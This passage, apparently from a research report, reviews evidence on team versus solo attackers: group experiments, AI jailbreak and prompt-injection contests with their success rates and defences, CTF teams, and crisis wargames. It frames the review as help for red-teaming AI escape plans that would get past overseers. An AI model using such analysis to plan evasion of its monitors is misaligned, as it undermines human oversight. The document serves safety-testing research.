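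Disagreement did not help in Stasser and Titus's experiment. They expected groups to uncover candidate A's merits more often if members started out split between B and C, but found no sign of this. The most likely explanation is that someone who solves the card puzzle can explain the answer to everyone else in a sentence or two, while a supporter of candidate A can only add another opinion. If so, a team of attackers should gain most from varied starting plans when it can test those plans.

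### Working apart and checking in

A team that starts with different plans may not keep them for long. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested whether limiting contact would help. Participants had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. They were in groups of three and didn't talk to each other. Depending on the group, they saw each other's latest routes after every round, after every third round, or never.

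| Contact among the three people | Found the shortest route | Distinct routes tried |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Intermittent | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

People in constant contact tried the fewest routes and found the shortest one least often. The difference between intermittent contact and no contact was not statistically reliable, so the experiment gives no firm reason to let attackers see each other's work if only the best plan matters. But the average route under intermittent contact was as good as under constant contact and better than with no contact.

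Even the person with the best route improved it after seeing the others' routes, and improved it most when the group had worked apart before sharing. A worse route can still contain a correct stretch that the best one lacks. This works as in the three-piece example, but only if people have first gone in different directions.

Bernstein and colleagues also gave participants a button that reloaded their own best route so far. Participants then tried 20% to 29% fewer distinct routes, and in all three arrangements they found the shortest route between 38% and 39% of the time. Attackers who keep returning to a saved draft could narrow their search in the same way, even if they never see a colleague's draft.

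A single mistake does less harm to a route than to an attack plan, though. One bad stretch makes a route slightly too long, and its owner can see exactly how long it is, whereas one bad step may make an attack plan fail completely without showing how close it came to working. Bernstein and colleagues expected that borrowing would not help on problems where very similar solutions can differ greatly in quality.

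### Committing to one plan early

A team with several candidate plans has to decide how long to keep comparing them. US Army doctrine called for staff to compare several courses of action before choosing one. Lussier (1992), in *Early Decisions and Concurrent Option Comparison in Problem Solving Groups*, tested this approach on groups of captains at a staff school. They had about five hours to plan the purchase of an imaginary training device, including where to put the machines, whom to hire and how to divide the training among units, all within a fixed budget. Three small teams in each group handled different parts of the problem, so a mistake by one could ruin the whole plan.

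In the first experiment, Lussier gave some groups instructions and help with comparing options. More of these groups compared options than groups without the help, but their plans were no better. Groups that compared options took about four hours on average to choose one, which left little time for the details.

In the second experiment, groups had 90 minutes to sketch three options and pick one. They then spent two hours developing it and half an hour looking for errors. These 33 groups scored 434 on average, compared with 309 for the 73 groups in the first experiment. Twelve of the earlier groups produced plans that would have delivered no training, but none of the later groups did.

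Lussier did not assign groups at random to the two experiments, and the second procedure added a halfway presentation and a set time for checking errors. Early commitment may therefore explain only part of the difference. The experiments compared ways for a team to plan, but because all the captains worked in groups, they did not test whether a team plans better than an individual. The same exercise also complicates the advice to use people who know each other. In earlier sessions, on day 30 of the course, groups of captains from different classes averaged 410, while groups from a single class averaged 285. Lussier suspected that friction had built up among classmates.

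Committing early obviously reduces the variety of plans a team considers, though Lussier didn't measure this effect. Captains needed about an hour to understand the problem, so they had perhaps half an hour to think of three options before dropping two. Lussier thought committing early worked because the problem had many acceptable solutions, and how well each turned out depended on the details. He advised taking longer when the planners are novices, when finding the best option matters, or when many options look attractive but have hidden flaws.

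Attackers facing unfamiliar safeguards are often in that last position. If several teams each commit to a plan after 90 minutes, they may all choose the one that comes to mind first, and the tester will receive several polished versions of it. Each version is more likely to work than a rough sketch, but coverage could be lower than if the same people had kept more of their sketches.

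## How much does a crowd of jailbreakers find that its best member misses?

Laboratory groups rarely have more than five members, but hundreds of people enter public contests to break AI models. Most of them work alone, and the organisers combine their successes afterwards, so a contest is a rough natural test of pooled individuals. Some contests, such as the one in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), took entries from teams instead, so they are evidence about teamwork. A contest for individuals can show how much many people working separately find that one good attacker misses, though not whether talking to each other would have helped.

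A pool always does at least as well as its best member, so a tester needs to know how much better the pool does and whether many people or only a few are responsible for the difference.

### Twenty-nine scenarios

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set out to break 12 published defences for language models, using automated attacks and an online contest with more than 500 entrants. Entrants used *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI reads, such as an email, so that the AI acts for the attacker. An automated search attacked 29 of the contest's scenarios, each of which paired a model with a defence.

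| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All entrants together | 100% |
| Best of the three people who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The best individual therefore missed about seven scenarios, all of which others broke. But the comparison included only three people, and would have left out an entrant who tried 28 scenarios and broke 27.

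Entrants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Nasr and colleagues say the comparison would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each. Someone who gave up on a scenario after a few tries counts as having missed it, so the 25-point gap includes both plans the best person couldn't find and plans they hardly looked for.

The search was also at a disadvantage because it had only a single run of up to 800 queries per scenario, while up to several hundred people attacked the same scenario independently. Results varied a lot between runs of the search, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped it significantly. The crowd already had the benefit of many independent attempts.

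The crowd got a perfect score even though its members often failed. Against some of the defended models, fewer than one attempt in a hundred worked. Nasr and colleagues warn that beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly can lower the average. A tester who looked only at the attack success rate might think a defence had nearly held, even though at least one person had got past it.

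The 100% reveals little about the individual attackers, because Lorge and Solomon's formula shows that it could have come from hundreds of weak attackers or four strong ones, as long as they don't all fail on the same scenarios. Suppose all attempts succeed or fail independently. If 300 people each had a 2% chance of breaking each scenario, together they would break all 29 about 93% of the time. Four people who each had a 75% chance would do so about 89% of the time.

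### Different minds or rare experts

One explanation for a crowd's advantage is that people think differently, so each new entrant may bring an idea that nobody else would have had. An organiser who believes this should recruit widely and keep everybody. The other explanation is that most entrants add nothing, and a larger crowd is just more likely to include a rare expert. In that case, the organiser should treat the contest as a talent search and hire the winners.

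Under both explanations, a crowd has the same chance of finding any single plan. If one person in a hundred is an expert who always finds the plan, a random crowd of 10 has about a 10% chance of including one, a crowd of 100 has a 63% chance, and a crowd of 464 has a 99% chance. The chances are the same if there are no experts and everybody has a 1% chance of thinking of the plan.

The two explanations for a crowd's advantage, expertise and different ways of thinking, predict different results when there are several plans to find. If expertise explains it, the same few people should find most of the hard plans. If different ways of thinking explain it, different people should find different plans. Distinguishing between them requires evidence of who found which plans, because the crowd's total is consistent with both.

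### Who found what

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest hosted by the AI security company Gray Swan. In the contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the model's reply to its user.

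The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, whether measured by attempts or by successes. If the same 50 people led on both counts, they made about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for everybody else, and roughly 3% of attempts succeeded in both groups. That would suggest that persistence mattered more than talent. Dziemian and colleagues instead infer that a small number of skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results, which would support the rare-expert explanation. Strong attackers may have chosen harder targets, which would hide their skill in these figures.

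CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government centre that helped with the analysis, recommends such contests for learning what "dedicated adversaries" can find. These figures are consistent with that dedication, which also means that a contest with 464 listed participants may have searched only as effectively as a much smaller crowd.

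Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that people could reuse on new targets after changing only a few words. They used software to sort successful attacks into families with similar text, and kept the five families that had worked in at least three scenarios.

| Family | Similar attacks | Scenarios where they worked | Models they worked on | People who contributed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
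| 1 | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Four different people contributed the first four families. This supports part of each explanation. Hardly any of the 464 entrants found a widely reusable attack, but no single expert found them all. The person who contributed the first family, which worked in more scenarios than any other, contributed nothing to the next three. An organiser who had hired only that person might never have seen those three.

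The grouping method may overstate how many of these discoveries were made by one person alone. Attacks by one person tend to share wording, while two people with the same idea may word it so differently that the software puts their attacks in separate groups. Dziemian and colleagues add that people may arrive at similar attacks because they already know the same techniques, so the nine contributors to the fifth family may not all have invented it independently.

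The number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. However, the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so fifty variations on one attack could count as fifty successes. For several models the rise became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because somebody found an effective approach and reused it. The continued rise is therefore only weak evidence that the crowd was still finding new plans when the contest ended, and estimating how many plans nobody has found requires other data.

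On Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, the crowd broke only 13 of the 37 scored scenarios in about 12,000 attempts, well short of the clean sweep in Nasr and colleagues' contest. The same crowd broke all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models this crowd attacked. Sampled attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 0% of the time. Another thousand easy successes would probably not have produced the missing hard ones, which suggests that expertise matters more than the size of the crowd. These results don't show that the hard and easy attacks came from different people.

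### Five people with the same score

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming challenge, held in March and April 2025, was larger. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) count almost 2,000 entrants and about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Entrants tried to make 22 models carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and between them they succeeded with every model on every behaviour.

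The ranking counted each combination of model and behaviour once per person, however many times that person broke it. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* gives these final scores:

| Final rank | Combinations broken | Compared with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 924 each | 100% |
| 10th | 835 | 90% |
| 50th | 476 | 52% |
| 100th | 163 | 18% |

Five people are unlikely to have tied at 924 by chance. That number equals 21 models times 44 behaviours, and some models were added late, so it was probably the maximum score. If so, the rest of the crowd found no scored combination of model and behaviour that any of the five had missed.

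This is nearly the opposite of the result in Nasr and colleagues' contest, where the best individual missed a quarter of the scenarios. One likely reason is that the 2025 challenge gave people a month and paid them for breaking as many combinations as possible, so the best attackers had good reason to try them all. This makes it more plausible that uneven effort caused much of the 25-point gap in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

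Still, a score of 924 may reflect fewer than 924 ideas. Zou and colleagues found that most attacks suited a particular target, but a significant minority worked across many models and behaviours with small changes. The five leaders could have used five different approaches or the same one. The ranking measures how many targets attackers broke, but a defender also needs to know how many separate weaknesses they used.

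The person in 50th place broke about half of the combinations. If seven people at that level each missed a random half, together they would break more than 99% and nearly match a leader. But they probably broke many of the same ones, because attempts on the easiest model succeeded more than four times as often as attempts on the hardest. If all seven broke the same easy models, together they would break only slightly more combinations than one of them alone.

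Gray Swan also paid a $300 bounty to the first person to break all of a week's new behaviours on a given model. A count of the published winners shows that 20 people won the 86 bounties, 27 of which went to people who finished outside the top ten. One entrant won six and finished 90th overall. Someone hiring by total score would have passed over this entrant, who was very quick on particular targets, although the leaders eventually broke the same targets.

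The pattern was different on the hardest models. Four people, all of whom finished in the top ten, won all 12 bounties on the three models with the lowest attack success rates. This is probably the best evidence for rare experts in any of these contests, though the bounties only show who succeeded first, so others may have succeeded later. Together with the four solitary families in Dziemian and colleagues' data, it suggests that few people can find the hard attacks, and that those people don't all find the same ones.

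### Recruiting more widely

Recruiting widely may help a tester find both rare experts and people who know things the experts don't. A public exercise in autumn 2024 was designed partly to reach the second group. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that companies' own red teams fall short on coverage, partly because their members are too alike. Their exercise, part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was open to any adult living in the United States. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as security specialists, and 457 people enrolled.

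Participants tried to make one AI application reveal the plots of television series, another give harmful food advice and a third invent travel information. Everyday knowledge could help with these tasks. For example, someone who cooks for a child with allergies may notice a dangerous recipe that a programmer would miss. An AI escape plan depends more on how software and oversight work, so a lawyer or a cook might add less, although someone who has worked in a data centre might add a good deal.

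The organisers' next step fits the talent-search view. They held a second exercise in person, with two teams of red teamers chosen from the 30 highest scorers in the first. Kennedy and colleagues say these people still came from a wide range of backgrounds. An open contest can therefore serve both purposes, as long as the people who score well aren't all alike.

The exercise doesn't show that varied backgrounds produced varied attacks. To test that, the organisers would have needed a second crowd of the same size and skill whose members had similar backgrounds. In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) scored the applications and not the attackers. But it also used a questionnaire to ask each red teamer how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and what strategy they had started with. Researchers could match those answers to people's backgrounds to check whether people with different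 backgrounds attack in different ways.

The 2025 Gray Swan challenge recruited newcomers more directly. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* promised $100 each to the first 50 new users to score a success. This rewarded newcomers for breaking anything, even something thousands of people already knew how to break. A bonus for attacks unlike any earlier submission would have tested more directly whether new people bring new ideas.

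Gray Swan is now recruiting on a larger scale. In October 2026, it announced in its *Latest News* a $300,000 challenge for people of all backgrounds, which the company presents as a search for the next generation of AI red teamers. The announcement included no results, so Dziemian and colleagues' figures from March 2026 appear to be the latest detailed ones. We could learn more from the new challenge than from the old ones if Gray Swan published which kinds of attack each person found.

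### Prizes and tips

These contests pay for different things than laboratory studies that pool individuals' work. Nasr and colleagues gave prizes of up to $8,000 to the top scorers, and shorter successful attacks earned more points. The shortest successful attack on each challenge also won $200, which anyone could take by finding a shorter one. This encouraged people to keep working on scenarios that others had already broken, but it also rewarded them for shortening a known attack, even if that added nothing to the variety of attacks.

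The 2025 challenge set aside $45,000 to divide among entrants in proportion to how many combinations they broke, with up to $15,000 for each stage. Breaking the same combination again in a quite different way earned nothing more, so the sensible strategy was to find one attack that worked and try it everywhere. The results therefore probably understate how many kinds of attack the entrants could have found. The gap may be largest for the best entrants, who had the most combinations left to break.

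Individual prizes also give people a reason to keep half-finished ideas to themselves, so a contest that pays only for complete successes collects few of the partial ideas that an organiser could combine into a plan. The crowd's total therefore understates what its members knew between them, probably by the widest margin for complicated plans, which matter most for an AI escape.

The effect of sharing between entrants is less obvious. Gray Swan prohibits people from discussing or sharing jailbreaks before it awards the prizes, unless a contest's rules say otherwise. But entrants can talk to each other on its official Discord chat server, and many techniques are public before a contest begins. Entrants can also pass on hints without sharing a whole attack, and organisers can't see every private message.

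If tips do circulate, the entrants are partly an interacting group, and their successes are no longer independent. A tip lets the best person break targets that otherwise only others would have broken. It may also reduce the crowd's variety by drawing many people towards the same approach, as planted suggestions did in Kohn and Smith's brainstorming experiment. Both effects narrow the gap between what the crowd breaks and what its best member breaks, so the gap might have been wider among entrants who had never seen each other's work or the same public list of techniques.

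## How do attackers work when they enter as teams?

Hackers have long competed in teams as well as alone, in contests called *capture the flag* (CTF). Organisers prepare systems with deliberate weaknesses and hide a string of text, the flag, in each one. Entrants who break in can submit the flag for points. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes two main formats. In the more common one, *jeopardy*, entrants choose from unrelated problems in categories such as cryptography or web security. In *attack-defence*, teams try to take over servers while fixing weaknesses in those they already hold, and they earn points for as long as they stay in control.

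The competition format affects what a team's score measures. Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out that members of a jeopardy team often take different categories and may hardly speak to each other. Their score is then the sum of what each member solved, which makes them very similar to pooled individuals. Attack-defence requires more coordination because the team has to keep deciding how to split its time between attacking and repairing.

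### How five winning teams divided the work

picoCTF is a two-week jeopardy contest run by Carnegie Mellon University and open to all ages. In 2019, 18,201 teams solved at least one of its 124 problems. Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021), in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, held focus groups with 17 of the 25 members of the top five teams.

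All five teams relied on specialists. Each specialist took charge of a category, and teams recruited people to fill the gaps. Members said this stopped two people from unknowingly working on the same problem. It also made them feel responsible for their own category, and let them decide when to ask for help and what kind.

A specialist could, however, get stuck on a problem nobody else understood. To deal with this, some teams gave members a second speciality, and others made sure everybody knew the basics of every category. One team had no specialist in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, so its members solved those problems together. Team members therefore often talked when they ran into difficulty. This is close to the order that worked well in Girotra and colleagues' product experiment, where people thought alone before they met.

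Even these teams had trouble keeping track of who was doing what. They tried task boards, spreadsheets and separate chat channels, but none met all their needs, and members complained about searching through old messages.

The members of the second- and third-placed teams had never worked together before, and the top three teams worked entirely online. This seems to conflict with Gruenfeld and colleagues' finding that familiarity helped groups whose members held different clues. The likely reason is that most picoCTF problems fall within one speciality, so a cryptographer, for example, can often solve one alone without having to persuade teammates to share what they know.

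### What the winners can't show

Cuevas and colleagues did not interview any teams that did badly, so we don't know whether those teams specialised too. Suppose nine in ten of all the teams divided their work by speciality, and that doing so had nothing to do with winning. Five teams picked at random would then all have specialised 59% of the time.

Thirteen teams solved all 124 problems, so they were ranked only by speed. Specialising may well have made the top five faster, but this contest can't show that it led them to solutions other teams didn't find. The study also didn't compare teams with people who entered alone.

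Cuevas and colleagues nevertheless argue that *bug bounty* programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, should let people work in teams. They cite research showing that 30% to 40% of submissions to such programmes are duplicates, partly because people compete for the same rewards. This duplication is a drawback of using separate attackers. Teams should reduce it by dividing the work, but an organiser could also reduce it by giving separate people different areas to search.

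### Specialists under attack

*Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (2018) compared better and worse teams of defenders. It followed eight teams of eight students through a two-day contest in 2017. Each team had to keep a fictional company's network running, deal with routine requests and write reports on break-ins while a red team attacked.

Teams whose members covered more roles kept services running better, even after the researchers controlled for experience and how well the team collaborated. But teams with more experience and fewer roles scored higher on reports about break-ins. Neither role coverage, experience, nor collaboration independently predicted how well a team held off the attackers, the score most closely related to attack plans.

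Eight teams are very few for an analysis with three predictors and four outcomes, so even the positive results are tentative. They do suggest that the value of specialising depends on the task. The same paper discusses similar evidence from the previous year's contest, in which students wore sensors that recorded when they were face to face. Teams with less face-to-face contact kept their services running better, while teams with more handled urgent, unexpected requests better.

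Yam (2016), in *Strategies used in capture-the-flag events contributing to team performance*, studied attackers using recorded network traffic from the attack-defence contest at the DEF CON 22 hacker convention. Several teams captured and reused their opponents' attacks. Some also automated their attacks or went after the computers rival players were using. A team's successful attacks may therefore include ideas taken from another team, so counting them could overstate how many it invented. Network traffic also can't show whether an idea came from one member or from a discussion.

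### Repeated successes in an AI contest

Some AI contests accept teams too. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes one held for a conference on secure machine learning. Teams first built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret string, then tried to extract the secrets that other teams were protecting. The models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are out of date, but the contest produced an unusually good record of which teams attacked which defences.

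Sixty-five teams attacked the 44 accepted defences, and 35 of those teams extracted at least one secret. Debenedetti and colleagues counted the attacks on each defence both by person and by team, so two teammates who broke the same defence count as two in the first tally and one in the second.

| | Counted by person | Counted by team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences attacked | 1,800 | 1,186 | 614 |
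| Defences broken | 747 | 610 | 137 |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows that at least 137 of the 747 successes (18%) repeated a teammate's. The true number may be a little higher, because the contest recorded a success only when somebody submitted the right secret. Attempts overlapped more than successes did. About a third of the time that a person took on a defence, a teammate had already tried it.

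Not all of this effort was wasted, and the scoring rules may explain part of it. Teams could practise on any defence as much as they liked without affecting their score. In the scored stage, a team could earn up to 1,000 points for a defence before bonuses, but lost 50 for every extra conversation it started with that defence, so it made sense to rehearse first. If one member worked out an attack in practice and another used it in the scored stage, the data would show two successes even though they had divided the work. Teammates may also have broken the same defence in different ways, which a defender would want to know about.

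A second attempt could also succeed where the first had failed. People broke 41.5% of the defences they attacked, while teams broke 51.4%. A team gets credit if any of its members succeeds, so this gap is not evidence that discussion helped.

Building defences may have helped people attack them. Two of the three best attacking teams were also among the three best defending teams, though they may simply have been good at both. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, participants often assumed, correctly, that other teams would build defences like their own. A red team might gain more from adding somebody who has built safeguards than another experienced attacker.

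### One person against five

LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's contest for attacks on a simulated email assistant, was much larger. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues report in *LLMail-Inject* (2025) that 621 people formed 292 teams and made 370,724 attempts in the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft's announcement of the results put the number of teams at 224. Each of the 40 levels combined a task, a model and a defence.

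The contest produced a direct, if tiny, comparison between a team and individuals. According to Microsoft, these were the top four:

| Place | People in the team | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 36 |
| 2nd | 5 | 36 |
| 3rd | 1 | 35 |
| 4th | 1 | 35 |

One person solved as many levels as a team of five, and ranked higher because the scoring rewarded early solutions and levels that few others had solved. Individuals took three of the top four places, but this doesn't show that teamwork fails to help, because it could have happened by chance. The 621 people entered in 292 teams of at most five, so as many as 72% of the teams could have had only one member.

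The rules also made it harder for a team to benefit from having more members. Microsoft limited each team to one entry a minute, whatever its size, so five people working at the same time could each test an idea only once every five minutes. Abdelnabi and colleagues say the organisers allowed teams many attempts after the first few days, so the limit may have mattered most early on. Prizes also went to the team as a whole, which gave strong attackers a reason to enter alone. The winner received $4,000, while the second-placed team had $3,000 to share, or $600 each if they split it equally.

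The scores don't show whether the winner and the five-person team solved the same 36 levels. Together, they may have solved as few as 36 or as many as all 40.

### When attackers can't reuse what worked

In March 2025 Microsoft opened a second phase, which brought in another 218 people and 110 teams. A new filter blocked attacks that had succeeded in the first phase, along with close variants, so people had a reason to look for new attacks.

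Some evidence suggests they found it. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran one of the original detectors on attacks from both phases, and it caught 60% from the first phase but only 43% from the second. Another detector, which used a language model to judge each email, caught 99% from the first phase and 97% from the second.

Nobody in the second phase beat the contest's stronger model when all the defences were active. We can't tell whether people had run out of ideas, because the organisers improved several other defences when they added the filter.

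### A comparison that the data would allow

Both contests released data that identify the team behind each attempt, so researchers could compare teams of different sizes. Debenedetti and colleagues' data also identify the person. A researcher could repeatedly draw three people who had entered alone, pool their results, and compare them with those of teams that had three active members. If the real teams broke more defences, that would be some evidence that working together helped. The same method could show whether the real teams also broke different defences from the pooled individuals, or only more of them.

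The LLMail-Inject data label teams but not their individual members, so a researcher would need to get the size of each team from Microsoft. A comparison of teams with individuals would also have to account for the limit on entries, since three people entering separately could make three times as many attempts as a team of three. One solution is to compare equal numbers of attempts from teams and individuals. The second phase would be better for measuring variety because its filter removed much of the repetition.

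No such comparison seems to have been published for either contest. One obstacle is that people chose whether to join a team. Beginners may have teamed up for company, or experts because they already worked together, and either tendency could hide or exaggerate the effect of teamwork. Results also varied widely between teams. Against the language-model judge, teams that eventually succeeded needed 506 attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 948, so a small difference between large and small teams would be very hard to detect.

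### How much does duplicated effort cost?

Duplication does the most harm when flaws are easy to see. If a system has 100 places where a flaw might be, and five attackers each have time to search 20, they can cover all 100 by dividing the places between them. If each attacker independently picks 20 at random, any given place has only a 67% chance of being searched.

However, someone can search the right place and still miss the flaw. In that case a second search is useful, as the next table shows.

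| Chance that one search of the right place finds the flaw | Five people who divide the places | Five people who choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.6% |

When flaws are hard to spot, dividing the work hardly helps. The table is based on the assumption that a second person is as likely as the first to notice the flaw. A second search is worth less if everybody has the same blind spot, and could be worth more if the second person has a different speciality. People also don't choose where to look at random. If all five start with the same 20 obvious places, they will never look at the other 80, and dividing the work becomes far more valuable.

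Software companies have faced a similar question about *inspections*, in which several reviewers look for faults in the same code or design document. Traditionally, the reviewers then meet to go through it together. In 1993 Lawrence Votta, a researcher at AT&T, questioned whether these meetings were worth holding, because they turned up few faults that reviewers hadn't already found on their own. Later controlled experiments by Adam Porter, Philip Johnson and others broadly supported his doubts. Groups that met did not reliably find more faults than separate reviewers whose lists the researchers combined, though meetings did help weed out false alarms.

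These inspections are probably a better guide to red teaming than brainstorming is, because reviewers search a real object for faults and can often prove they have found one. Meetings were good at discarding false alarms, perhaps because a reviewer can also show colleagues that a supposed fault is harmless. By contrast, the groups in Girotra and colleagues' experiment couldn't prove which product idea was best.

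Evidence from a security contest is more favourable to larger teams. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes a contest in which teams wrote software in one phase and looked for bugs in it in another. All but three of the 108 bug-hunting teams had also tried to write software. Each additional member of a bug-hunting team was associated with about one more security bug found, on average. But adding one more person to a group of people working separately would usually turn up more bugs too, so we would need to know how many new bugs that person would add before crediting teamwork.

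### Finishing a long attack

Teams should have their greatest advantage on attacks with several stages, as in the earlier example of a plan that needs three pieces of knowledge. Most entrants did not complete such an attack in a ten-day AI contest held in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 98% of the 217 active entrants solved the introductory problem, but only 34% solved the final one, which took several steps. Another 44% started the final problem but did not solve it.

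Bozdemir and colleagues use "players" and "teams" interchangeably for those 217 entrants, so their figures can't show whether people with teammates were more likely to finish. Their records identify both users and teams, so they may be able to check. Because the contest had both easy and hard problems, they could also test whether teamwork matters mainly for long attacks. If it does, teams should have had little advantage on the first problem and a clear one on the last.

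Until somebody runs that test, the best evidence comes from the picoCTF winners, who said that when they got stuck, they turned to a teammate with a second speciality, then to the rest of the team. Attackers working separately can't do this, even if an organiser recruits the same mix of specialists and gives each a different area to search.

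## Are teams in wargames bolder or more cautious than people deciding alone?

A picoCTF team that picked the wrong problem lost a little time, but someone trying to get an AI past its overseers may have only one try, because a failed attempt can show the overseers what the AI is trying to do. So a team with a good list of plans still has to choose one, and it might choose a bolder plan than its members would have alone.

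Most wargames can't show whether teams are bolder or more cautious than people deciding alone. In a typical wargame, a small team called a *cell* plays one side in a simulated conflict. The cell reads a scenario, discusses it and hands in a plan, and then umpires or an opposing cell decide what happens next. Few organisers also give the scenario to people playing alone, or assign people at random to play alone or in a cell. So if a cell of five officers orders an attack, nobody can tell whether any of the five would have ordered it alone. Organisers usually build a game to explore a problem, and they rarely repeat it with the same scenario and starting conditions. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) add in *Wargaming as a Methodology* that the "guild-like communities" around wargames have often resisted the methods of social science.

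### A wargame with 115 teams

The same three researchers designed the International Crisis Wargame to be repeatable. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on 580 players, most of them senior professionals, in 115 teams. The researchers randomly assigned players to teams of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The neighbour seized a disputed region in the first scenario, then invaded and prepared its nuclear weapons in the second. The teams had no live opponent and no umpire, so they all faced the same situation.

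The intelligence each team received varied, again at random. Some teams learned that they had a secret cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such an attack against them.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| We have a secret attack, they don't | 41% | 21% |
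| Both sides have one | 38% | 11% |
| They have a secret attack, we don't | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side has one | 28% | 0% |

Fear of being disarmed did not make teams strike first. Many players on the vulnerable side said it had restrained them, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Teams with a hidden advantage took the biggest risks, which Schneider and colleagues attributed to overconfidence. The numbers are small, since 21% of a quarter of the teams is only about six teams. But if the pattern carries over to attacks on AI safeguards, a cell's boldness may depend a good deal on whether its members think they have found a weakness that nobody else knows about.

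Some of the vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or automated the launch, so that a cyberattack couldn't stop them from retaliating. This made an accidental war more likely, but these teams would look cautious if we counted only first strikes.

The game had no solo players because Schneider and colleagues wanted to imitate how governments make decisions. We therefore can't tell whether individuals would have used nuclear weapons more or less often than the teams, 9% of which did so in the second scenario. Adding individuals would be fairly easy, since every team filled in the same form listing sixteen possible actions, and a person working alone could fill it in too.

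### Do groups talk each other out of rash choices?

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, did compare groups with individuals. They ran three large online experiments on biases that can push foreign policy towards conflict. Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* explains the three biases, with help from two of the researchers:

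| Bias | What it does | Did deciding in a group reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking when facing a loss | People who are behind take gambles they would otherwise refuse | No, and it may have increased |
| Intentionality bias | The more an act hurts people, the more likely they are to think it was deliberate | No |
| Reactive devaluation | People think less of a proposal because the other side made it | No |

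Some groups had a leader and others decided as equals, but neither structure reduced the biases significantly. Groups with more varied members were about as biased as the rest and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

The first bias is the most directly relevant to escape plans. Suppose a red team's instructions say the AI will be shut down next week. Some extra boldness then makes sense, because the AI has less to lose. But people who see themselves as losing also tend to accept gambles that the odds don't justify, and these experiments suggest that group discussion won't correct this. A tester comparing a cell with an individual would need to tell both the same thing about what the AI stands to lose.

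Discussion can make a group either bolder or more cautious than its members were alone. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, found that groups discussing hypothetical dilemmas settled on riskier choices than their members had made alone, an effect psychologists called the *risky shift*. Later experiments found dilemmas on which groups became more cautious. The usual explanation now is *group polarisation*, in which discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. If that is right, groups have no general tendency towards boldness, and whether a cell of attackers becomes more daring or more careful should depend on which kind of plan its members already preferred.

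It would then matter a lot who is in the cell, and real governments provide some evidence of this. In a talk about 2,881 foreign policy discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, Kertzer (2022) argued that the advisers' own attitudes to the use of force shaped what the country did, even though the president had the final say. But presidents choose their advisers, so a warlike president may simply have appointed warlike people.

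### Bluffing by vote

The most precise measurements of boldness come from a game that resembles poker. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, had 114 people play it alone and 220 play it in teams of five. A coin flip makes the first player strong or weak, and only that player sees the result. The first player can concede, for a small loss, or escalate. If the first player escalates, the second player can back down or fight, and whoever is stronger wins the fight. A weak player who escalates is bluffing. The bluffer gains as much as conceding would have lost if the second player backs down, but loses considerably more than that if the second player fights.

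Team members never spoke to each other and voted at the same time. In some sessions, the majority decided. In the others, the team took the aggressive option if any of its five members voted for it.

| | Points lost by conceding | Points lost if the opponent calls the bluff | Individuals bluffed | Majority-rule teams bluffed | Teams where one vote was enough bluffed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
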